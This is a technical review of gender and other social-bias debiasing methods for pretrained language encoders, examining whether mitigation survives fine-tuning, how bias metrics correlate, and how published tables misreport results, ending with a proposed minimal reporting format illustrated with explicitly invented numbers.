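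SentenceDebias reduced the pretrained model's pronoun bias, measured with templates in the style of Kurita and colleagues. After fine-tuning, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify a surgeon if the surgeon was male. Even when SentenceDebias was applied at 50 times its normal strength, the gender gaps for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the untreated model. A version without any pretraining was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but its gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce nearly the same pattern, without the books and web pages that supposedly supplied the stereotypes.

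Steed and colleagues then used regression to separate the influence of the pretrained model's pronoun bias from the influence of the share of each occupation's biographies that use "she". When that share rose by 10%, the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates rose by 6.5%. When the pronoun bias fell by 0.3, about as much as debiasing changed it for nurses, the ratio rose by only 0.5%.

Steed and colleagues found that pretraining can still matter in their second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They deleted every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the training data. In a model without pretraining, the pattern of false alarms after the deletion was nearly uncorrelated with the original pattern (0.09). In pretrained RoBERTa, the correlation was still 0.93. The pretrained model had apparently learned from the web that "gay"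 often appears in insults, and the remaining comments did not correct this. One of their models labeled an input containing only the word "gay" as toxic.

### When mitigation survives fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one task with a bias penalty, instead of debiasing the pretrained model. They then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder again on a second task or dataset without the penalty.

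For hate speech, the penalty discourages the classifier from relying on group words:

$$\ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the ordinary classification error, $\phi(w,x)$ is how much removing group word $w$ from text $x$ changes the prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For gender, Jin and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to detect gender from the encoder's vectors, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail.

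The table shows bias on the final task, and lower scores are better. The hate-speech data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Each hate-speech score adds up how far the false positive rate for each group word differs from the overall rate. The coreference score is the WinoBias gap. The middle column is a control in which the model trained on the first task without any penalty.

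| First task → final task | Final task only | Both tasks, no penalty | Both tasks, penalty on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty when both halves of the data came from Gab. When the two datasets differed, roughly 70% to 77% of the improvement came simply from training on a second hate-speech dataset. When Stormfront came first, the penalty contributed 1.8 points, and the final score had a standard deviation of 3.3. Applying the penalty directly to the final task worked much better than any transfer, with scores of 3.8 to 4.8 on the three hate-speech rows.

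Results on a toxicity task supported transfer more clearly. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which they treated as harmless. Accuracy was 78.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 79.0% after a first task without the penalty, and 81.2% after adversarial training. But the method did not beat ordinary fine-tuning on the one transfer between gender tasks, because training first on biographies increased the coreference gap and the penalty reversed only part of that increase.

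Kaneko and colleagues present their results as contradicting those of Jin and colleagues, whose work they describe as covering one model and two gender datasets. Jin and colleagues did use only one model, but they used six datasets and three kinds of bias. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because the studies ran different tests. Jin and colleagues trained the encoder to avoid a particular error and then mostly tested it for the same error on similar texts, while Kaneko and colleagues debiased with general news text and tested on unrelated tasks. On gender, where the two studies overlap most, neither found a reliable advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

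Jin and colleagues got mixed results when they froze the encoder after the first task, which should preserve the mitigation if fine-tuning simply erases it. Freezing lowered the false-positive score from 12.2 to 7.8 when moving from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when moving from Gab to Stormfront. They suspect that a frozen encoder limits what the classifier can learn and pushes it towards crude cues. Still, freezing sometimes works well. CDA reduced gender bias in coreference for the 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints, where BERT's weights also stayed frozen while small classifiers trained on top.

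All of these encoder experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Newer work examines text generators, which developers often adapt by writing a prompt. Unlike the fine-tuning studies, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that bias in models such as Mistral does carry over to their prompted versions. This is plausible because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights and so can't overwrite what it learned. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so this result is only weak evidence about a fine-tuned BERT.

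### Do the two kinds of measure test the same bias?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that intrinsic and extrinsic scores disagree even in systems whose word vectors stayed frozen, so relearning can't be the whole explanation. They made static vectors more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart. They compared WEAT scores with gaps in precision and recall for coreference and hate-speech detection, in English and Spanish.

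No relationship between bias test scores and bias in the application held across all the conditions. For coreference, word2vec vectors showed a moderate positive correlation and fastText vectors showed none. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) object that the two kinds of test mostly measured different biases. One WEAT test compares math with arts, while WinoBias compares occupations such as physician and secretary. A method could weaken the first association without affecting the second. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors per condition and, for one version of WEAT, took the words from the application's test data.

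| WEAT word lists | Correlation with WinoBias gaps | Correlation with hate-speech gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gender lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Matched gender lists | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The change for WinoBias is large, but Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. They used the matched occupations, along with similar words, both to alter the vectors and to measure the result. The high correlation shows that strongly changing how "physician" relates to "he" and "she" affects a coreference test about physicians, but not that a WEAT score would predict bias for occupations outside the lists. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, a WinoBias gap of around 0.1 in F1 remained.

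Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task depends on more than the association between two sets of words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Coreference in WinoBias is much closer to what WEAT measures, because the system has to connect an occupation with a pronoun.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tried to align intrinsic and extrinsic measures for 19 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. They measured how much scores varied between groups, then correlated this variation across models. StereoSet did not correlate significantly with stereotypes in generated text for gender, race or religion.

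Aligning the measures sometimes raised their correlation. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT, the association test on natural sentences, with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with gender differences in generated toxicity rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Restricting StereoSet to the racial groups that both tests covered raised its correlation with generated stereotypes only from −0.18 to 0.08. Seven of the 19 models were unsuitable for generating text, and with the remaining 12, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The increase for CEAT is therefore notable, but the change for StereoSet could easily be noise.

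None of the 19 models had been debiased, so the study compares different models but doesn't show what happens when a model is changed. This matters because Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa's pronoun bias correlated at 0.43 with the gaps in occupation prediction before any intervention, but changing that bias barely affected the gaps. Wikipedia and online biographies come from the same society, so they contain similar patterns about nurses and surgeons. This shared source can make the two scores correlate even if lowering one doesn't change the other.

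The mismatch argument may also apply to the results of Kaneko and colleagues, whose extrinsic tests all concern gender. They name CrowS-Pairs as their test data but don't mention using only its gender pairs. If they used the whole dataset, 83% of the pairs concerned other characteristics. That would weaken the correlations, but it wouldn't explain why the debiased models had larger gender gaps than the original models in two of the three tasks.

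### Debiasing the application instead

Orgad and colleagues reversed the experiment by debiasing RoBERTa during fine-tuning and then examining its representations. They fine-tuned it to predict occupations, using training data that was either balanced or stripped of names and gendered words. They then froze the encoder, replaced the classification layer, and trained the new layer on the original, unbalanced data. If the encoder itself had changed, most of the improvement should have remained.

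The middle columns give the correlation between an occupation's gap in true positive rates and its share of women, before and after this retraining. The last column repeats the compression scores from the probes described earlier.

| Fine-tuning data | Before retraining | After retraining | Compression of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 4.12 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.52 |
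| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 3.57 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.70 |

Subsampling (balancing the data by dropping examples) looked by far the best, but most of the improvement vanished when Orgad and colleagues replaced the last layer. They confirmed how much that layer alone can affect the result by training one on subsampled data over a RoBERTa they had not fine-tuned. The correlation was only 0.15, although the encoder was exactly as biased as before. Subsampling therefore helps a developer who will keep the whole classifier, but not one who plans to reuse the encoder elsewhere.

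Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign of such superficial debiasing. For this measure of bias, compression explained 5% of the variation between runs before retraining and 30% afterwards. The scrubbed model complicates the advice because it had the lowest compression and regained almost no bias, but had lost very little bias on this measure to begin with. Although gender was harder to extract from that model, its errors still followed the stereotype.

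Compression tracked bias much more closely in coreference, where it explained 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap before retraining and 71% after. Adding gender-swapped examples to the training data cut the gap from 6.63 to 2.30 points. After retraining, the gap rose only to 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the model without debiasing, so over half of the improvement was in the encoder.

The success of subsampling seems to conflict with the findings of Steed and colleagues, who also balanced the biographies but saw almost no effect. One likely reason is that they had already removed the pronouns. When biographies contain "she", a classifier trained on unbalanced data can use the pronoun as a hint that someone is a nurse, and balancing the data makes that hint useless. Without pronouns, the classifier has to rely on subtler differences in how the biographies describe women and men, which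 balancing doesn't remove. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Two biases in one task

Even within a single task, one measure can improve while another stays bad. de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, masked the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and had models choose between "he" and "she". They then computed F1 separately for male and female pronouns, on sentences that fit the stereotype (pro) and sentences that go against it (anti):

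$$\text{stereotype} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|F^{m}_{pro} - F^{m}_{anti}| + |F^{f}_{pro} - F^{f}_{anti}|\big)$$

$$\text{skew} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|F^{m}_{pro} - F^{f}_{pro}| + |F^{m}_{anti} - F^{f}_{anti}|\big)$$

Stereotype measures whether the choice of pronoun follows the occupation, and skew measures a general preference for one gender. If "he" is correct in half the sentences and "she" in the other half, a model that always answers "he" has a male F1 of 66.7 and a female F1 of 0 on both sets, so its stereotype score is a perfect 0 but its skew is 66.7.

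| Model | Stereotype | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32.8 | 9.2 |
| RoBERTa, probabilities divided by a prior | 12.9 | 46.6 |
| BERT | 17.3 | 43.8 |
| DistilBERT | 1.3 | 61.2 |
| BERT fine-tuned on ordinary text | 7.9 | 57.2 |
| BERT fine-tuned on text with genders swapped | 0.1 | 49.8 |

The last two rows follow from the formulas and the published F1 scores. The paper's table reverses the two bias columns for the fine-tuned models, so de Vassimon Manela and colleagues credit the swapped text with eliminating skew, when it actually eliminated the stereotype score and left a strong preference for "he". Another result supports this reading. When they replaced every occupation with "person", the same model chose a female pronoun in at most 28% of sentences.

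They describe a trade-off between the two biases in untreated models, but some of it follows from how the scores are calculated. A model that almost always chooses "he" can't vary its choice much by occupation, so high skew lowers the stereotype score. DistilBERT is close to that extreme. The same effect could make a debiasing method look successful on a test that reports only the stereotype score. A writing tool built on the BERT model in the last row would no longer use "she" only for nurses and secretaries, but it would use "he" for most people.

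## What can a before-and-after table hide, and what should it report?

A correct table can still mislead, because someone chooses what to subtract, what to average and which rows to put side by side. The survey by Meade and colleagues is more careful than most debiasing papers. Later papers reuse its numbers, so its choices have spread widely.

### Changes measured from 50

Next to each stereotype score $s$, the survey prints an arrow and a number. They show how far the score moved towards or away from 50:

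$$\text{printed change} = |s_{\text{after}} - 50| - |s_{\text{before}} - 50|$$

A downward arrow means an improvement, even when the score itself went up. These are some of the CrowS-Pairs results:

| Model, bias type and method | Before | After | Actual change | Printed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, religion, SentenceDebias | 62.86 | 35.24 | −27.62 | ↑1.90 |
| ALBERT, religion, SentenceDebias | 60.00 | 25.71 | −34.29 | ↑14.29 |
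| RoBERTa, religion, SentenceDebias | 60.00 | 40.95 | −19.05 | ↓0.95 |
| ALBERT, race, CDA | 62.52 | 45.44 | −17.08 | ↓7.96 |
| ALBERT, gender, dropout | 48.09 | 51.53 | +3.44 | ↓0.38 |

GPT-2's score started 12.86 points above 50 and ended 14.76 points below it, so a fall of 27.62 points appears as a rise of 1.90 in distance from 50. The RoBERTa result is easier to misread because it counts as a small success. RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical sentence in 63 of the 105 religion pairs before debiasing and in 43 afterwards, but the printed change is 0.95, the same as if a single pair had switched.

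Minimizing distance from 50 is reasonable, since a strong preference for anti-stereotypes can also be a bias. But distance can't distinguish a small adjustment from a reversal of the preference. The survey also prints the final score, so a reader can work out the real change. A summary that only counts arrows omits it.

Rankings have the same problem. Lan and colleagues rank their method, HEIMAT, first for race on CrowS-Pairs with a score of 47.48, ahead of Bias Vector with 52.90. Over 516 pairs, the scores are 28 pairs apart, but their distances from 50 differ by only two pairs.

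### Averages over several tests

INLP reduced BERT's mean SEAT effect size for gender from 0.620 to 0.204, the best result in the survey. The six tests behind that average look less uniform:

| Test | Untreated BERT | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, first names | 0.931 | 0.317 | 0.350 |
| Career and family, gender terms | 0.090 | −0.354 | −0.298 |
| Math and arts, first names | 0.937 | 0.105 | 0.458 |
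| Math and arts, gender terms | −0.124 | −0.258 | −0.626 |
| Science and arts, first names | 0.858 | −0.004 | 0.462 |
| Science and arts, gender terms | 0.783 | 0.187 | 0.413 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.620 | 0.204 | 0.434 |

With each method, two of the six results moved further from zero. About 92% of INLP's improvement comes from the three tests that use first names. This is odd, because INLP learned from sentences sorted by words such as "he" and "actress", not by names. On the three tests with gender terms, the mean fell only from 0.332 to 0.266.

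Taking absolute values before averaging at least stops positive and negative results from cancelling. The plain mean of INLP's six results is −0.001, which would make it look as if INLP had removed all the bias.

The survey marks effect sizes that are significant at the 1% level with an asterisk, and neither −0.354 nor −0.626 has one. The missing asterisks don't show that these associations are negligible, because the permutation test only detects associations in the expected direction. In the survey's SEAT tables, positive effect sizes as small as 0.243 have an asterisk, while no negative one does, not even −0.667. A method can therefore remove significant results by turning positive associations negative.

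### Two formulas under one name

The survey did not score CrowS-Pairs with the original formula of Nangia and colleagues. The two formulas give these scores for untreated BERT-base:

| Bias type | Original formula | Survey's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.0 | 57.25 |
| Race | 58.1 | 62.33 |
| Religion | 71.4 | 62.86 |

With the original formula, the religion score is 13 points worse than the race score, but with the survey's formula they are almost equal. Switching formulas lowers the religion score by about 8.5 points, more than any of the five debiasing methods did for BERT in the survey.

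This matters when a paper takes its baseline from one source and its comparisons from another. In Lan and colleagues' table, untreated BERT scores 58.01 for gender and 58.12 for race, which fits the original formula. Below it are five older methods, whose ten CrowS-Pairs scores match the survey's to the second decimal. Lan and colleagues write that they ran these methods with default settings, but new runs of CDA and dropout would be very unlikely to match so exactly. The scores probably come from the survey, and so from the other formula. For race, the choice of baseline changes the result a great deal:

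| Method | Score | Change from 58.12 | Change from 62.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 56.70 | −1.42 | −5.63 |
| Dropout | 59.03 | +0.91 | −3.30 |
| INLP | 67.96 | +9.84 | +5.63 |
| SentenceDebias | 62.72 | +4.60 | +0.39 |
| Self-Debias | 56.70 | −1.42 | −5.63 |

Dropout appears to make BERT more biased in the newer table, although it reduced BERT's bias score in the survey. All five methods look worse there than they did against their own baseline, which makes the new method look better by comparison.

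Copying also introduces errors. For INLP's gender score on StereoSet, Lan and colleagues print 67.25 where the survey has 57.25, which turns a three-point improvement into a seven-point deterioration. Parihar and colleagues, who compare their Context-CDA with older methods, swap the survey's GPT-2 results for Self-Debias and SentenceDebias. For BERT, they swap the two methods' language modeling scores.

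The untreated BERT in the Context-CDA paper has a language modeling score of 79.87, against 84.17 in the survey. Compared with that lower baseline, Self-Debias seems to improve language modeling by more than four points, although it made practically no difference in the survey. Mixing the two sets of results also makes Context-CDA look worse, because its score of 78.67 is low beside the rows copied from the survey but only 1.2 points below its own baseline.

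Researchers can avoid these problems by rerunning the older methods with the same code, formula and checkpoint. If that takes too much time or compute, they can put the copied results in a separate table with the baselines from the original papers.

### Extra training without a control

In the survey, the CDA and dropout models had 2,000 more training steps on Wikipedia than the untreated model. A difference in scores could therefore come from the extra training rather than from the swapped words or the raised dropout.

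The survey has no model with the extra training alone. Still, CDA and dropout are very different interventions, so similar results from both suggest a common cause. Several of the SEAT results are strikingly similar:

| Result | Untreated | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one race test (SEAT-5) | 0.887 | 0.418 | 0.417 |
| BERT, Christian and Muslim terms with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.009 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
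| GPT-2, gender, mean of six tests | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| GPT-2, race, mean of seven tests | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| GPT-2, religion, mean of four tests | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

The two methods don't agree this closely everywhere, but swapping words and raising dropout are unlikely to have produced such similar numbers independently. The extra training probably accounts for most of the change in these rows, whether the scores improved or got worse. A proper control would train for the same number of steps on the same text, with the original words and normal dropout.

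Gandhi and colleagues include such a control by comparing RobustDebias with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, so that only the training objective differs. But the control's three SEAT averages for BERT (0.62, 0.62 and 0.49) equal the survey's figures for untreated BERT. In the CrowS-Pairs table, a BERT fine-tuned with another robust objective scores 57.25, 62.33 and 62.86, which also exactly match the survey's scores for untreated BERT. Fine-tuning on 157,076 sentences is very unlikely to leave all of these scores unchanged, so some rows may show scores for a model that was not fine-tuned.

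### Empty cells and an undescribed bug

The survey gives no SEAT scores for Self-Debias because the method can't affect them. Lan and colleagues instead fill the cell with the untreated model's score. Either choice is defensible if a note explains it. Without a note, readers could take an empty cell to mean that nobody ran the test, or a copied score to mean that the test found no effect.

Empty cells can also change a ranking. Drechsel and Herbold rank methods by their average position on StereoSet and SEAT, but for Self-Debias they use StereoSet alone. Self-Debias therefore ranks first for religion, with 0.70. Since it leaves SEAT scores unchanged, one could give it the untreated models' SEAT rank of 0.42. Its average would then be 0.56, below SentenceDebias (0.64) and CDA (0.58), though it would still rank first for race.

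In their survey, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy thank Matúš Pikuliak for finding a bug in their code, but they don't describe it or say which results it affected. The repository's README lists no corrections. The team may well have fixed the bug before publishing the final tables, but without a line about it in the README, anyone who copied figures from an earlier draft can't easily tell whether to replace them.

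The repository contains the commands that produce the published results, so other researchers can rerun them. Also publishing the models' answers to each item would let readers count the pairs for which a model's preference reversed after debiasing.

### Testing on what the model trained on

A test is circular when the intervention directly trains the quantity that the test measures, usually because both use the same words. For example, Hossain and colleagues trained their model on sentences with the same pronouns and 60 occupations as their test. They also used their bias score to monitor the training.

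The large improvement in that score doesn't show that the training affected any other occupation or gendered word. Hossain and colleagues could have trained on 30 occupations and tested on the other 30, much as Webster and colleagues did with first names.

They could also have run an even easier check with the models they already had. They debiased separate models for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for 29 pairs of names, but scored each model only on the words it had trained on. Scoring the "he" and "she" model on names would have shown whether debiasing on those pronouns also affected names.

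They also plot the debiased models' probabilities for ten of the occupations, masking first the gendered word and then the occupation, but these plots reuse the training words. The only other task they test is film reviews, where they measure accuracy over ten runs. They conclude that debiasing had no significant effect because all nine p-values exceed 0.01. Four of the nine are below the more common threshold of 0.05, although three of those four changes are improvements. One accuracy, 98.06% for DistilBERT, is probably a misprint for 90.86%, because an increase from 90.48% to 98.06% would give a far smaller p-value than the published 0.033.

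Circularity can be partial, and it is easy to miss when the word lists are in appendices. The survey's religion SEAT tests use 18 terms for Christians, Muslims and Jews, and CDA's swap list includes 14 of them. CDA lowered BERT's average on these tests from 0.492 to 0.339. Dropout, which uses no word list, lowered it to 0.377, so about three quarters of CDA's improvement doesn't require the shared words. The missing training control is a bigger problem here than the overlap.

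Choosing a method's settings by its test scores is circular too. Lan and colleagues tried twelve combinations of the number of prompts and the share of words used, and scored each on CrowS-Pairs. Overall scores ranged from 61.21, slightly worse than untreated BERT, to 51.86, and their main result uses the setting that scored 51.86. Parihar and colleagues likewise chose how many sentences to filter out by comparing results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Some of the improvement in such cases may come from picking a version that scored well by chance. Drechsel and Herbold avoided this by choosing among their edited models with separate data before running StereoSet and SEAT.

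### What recent papers report

The table covers five papers from 2025 and 2026 that debias encoders. "Application" means a measure of bias, not just accuracy, in a system built on the model.

| Paper | Bias tests | Repeated debiasing runs | Uncertainty | Language modeling | Bias in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Own score for pronouns and names | Five | Standard deviation over runs | None | None |
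| Drechsel and Herbold | StereoSet, SEAT | None given in the main text | 95% bootstrap intervals | StereoSet's score | None in the main comparison |
| Gandhi and colleagues | StereoSet, SEAT, CrowS-Pairs | One run per method | None in the main tables | StereoSet's score | None |
| Parihar and colleagues | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | None reported | None | StereoSet's score | Occupation prediction, similarity, inference |
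| Lan and colleagues | CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, SEAT | None reported | None | None | None |

None of the five papers combines repeated runs, a language modeling measure and a test of bias in an application. Lan and colleagues report StereoSet's stereotype score without the accompanying language modeling score. They report accuracy on GLUE, but the models had further training for those tasks, which can repair damage from debiasing.

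Parihar and colleagues' table shows why the language modeling score matters. It marks INLP's stereotype score of 49.16 as the best for BERT. But the INLP model's language modeling score is 50.25, about what random choice would give, so its near-perfect stereotype score is worthless.

Parihar and colleagues are also the only ones to measure bias after fine-tuning on several tasks. They describe Context-CDA as better than plain CDA on sentence similarity and about as good on occupation prediction and inference. This result is modest, and it is fair to publish it beside the larger improvements on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. But it compares two versions of CDA, and a developer deciding whether to debias at all needs a comparison with the untreated model.

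### A minimal report

Meade and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation must rigorously examine how debiasing affects language modeling, and they warn against drawing definite conclusions from these bias tests alone. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to name the harm they want to reduce. Aribandi and colleagues ask them to limit their conclusions to the checkpoint they tested, and Delobelle and colleagues ask them to test the model's applications.

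The problems above and this advice suggest a minimum report that fits in one row of a table. The example below shows such a row as a column, with invented results for CDA on the public BERT-base.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Weaker gender stereotypes in this checkpoint and in an occupation classifier built on it |
| Test | CrowS-Pairs, 262 gender pairs, original formula |
| Untreated model | 58.0 (152 pairs) |
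| Same extra training, no swaps | 57.6 (151 pairs) |
| Same extra training, with swaps | 53.4 (140 pairs) |
| Change from the control | −4.2 points, 95% interval −8.1 to −0.3 |
| Pairs that switched | 19 away from the stereotype, 8 towards it |
| Change in five repeats | −2.7 to −5.0 points, mean −4.0 |
| Pairs with no word from the swap list | 90 pairs, change of −1.1 points (one pair) |
| Pseudo-perplexity on news text (untreated, control, swaps) | 5.2, 5.1, 5.2 |
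| Gap in true positive rates between women and men (untreated, control, swaps) | 14.5, 14.4, 14.1 points |
| Change in that gap from the control | −0.3 points, 95% interval −1.4 to 0.8 |

A paper that uses SEAT would list every test with its sign, and a method that trains nothing would need no training control. In this example, the method lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0 to 53.4, which is all a conventional table would have shown. The drop was repeatable and came without measurable damage to the model's language ability. But nearly all of it was in pairs that contain swapped words, and the classifier treats women and men much as it did before. The row therefore supports the first half of the claim only for the listed words, and it doesn't support the second half.
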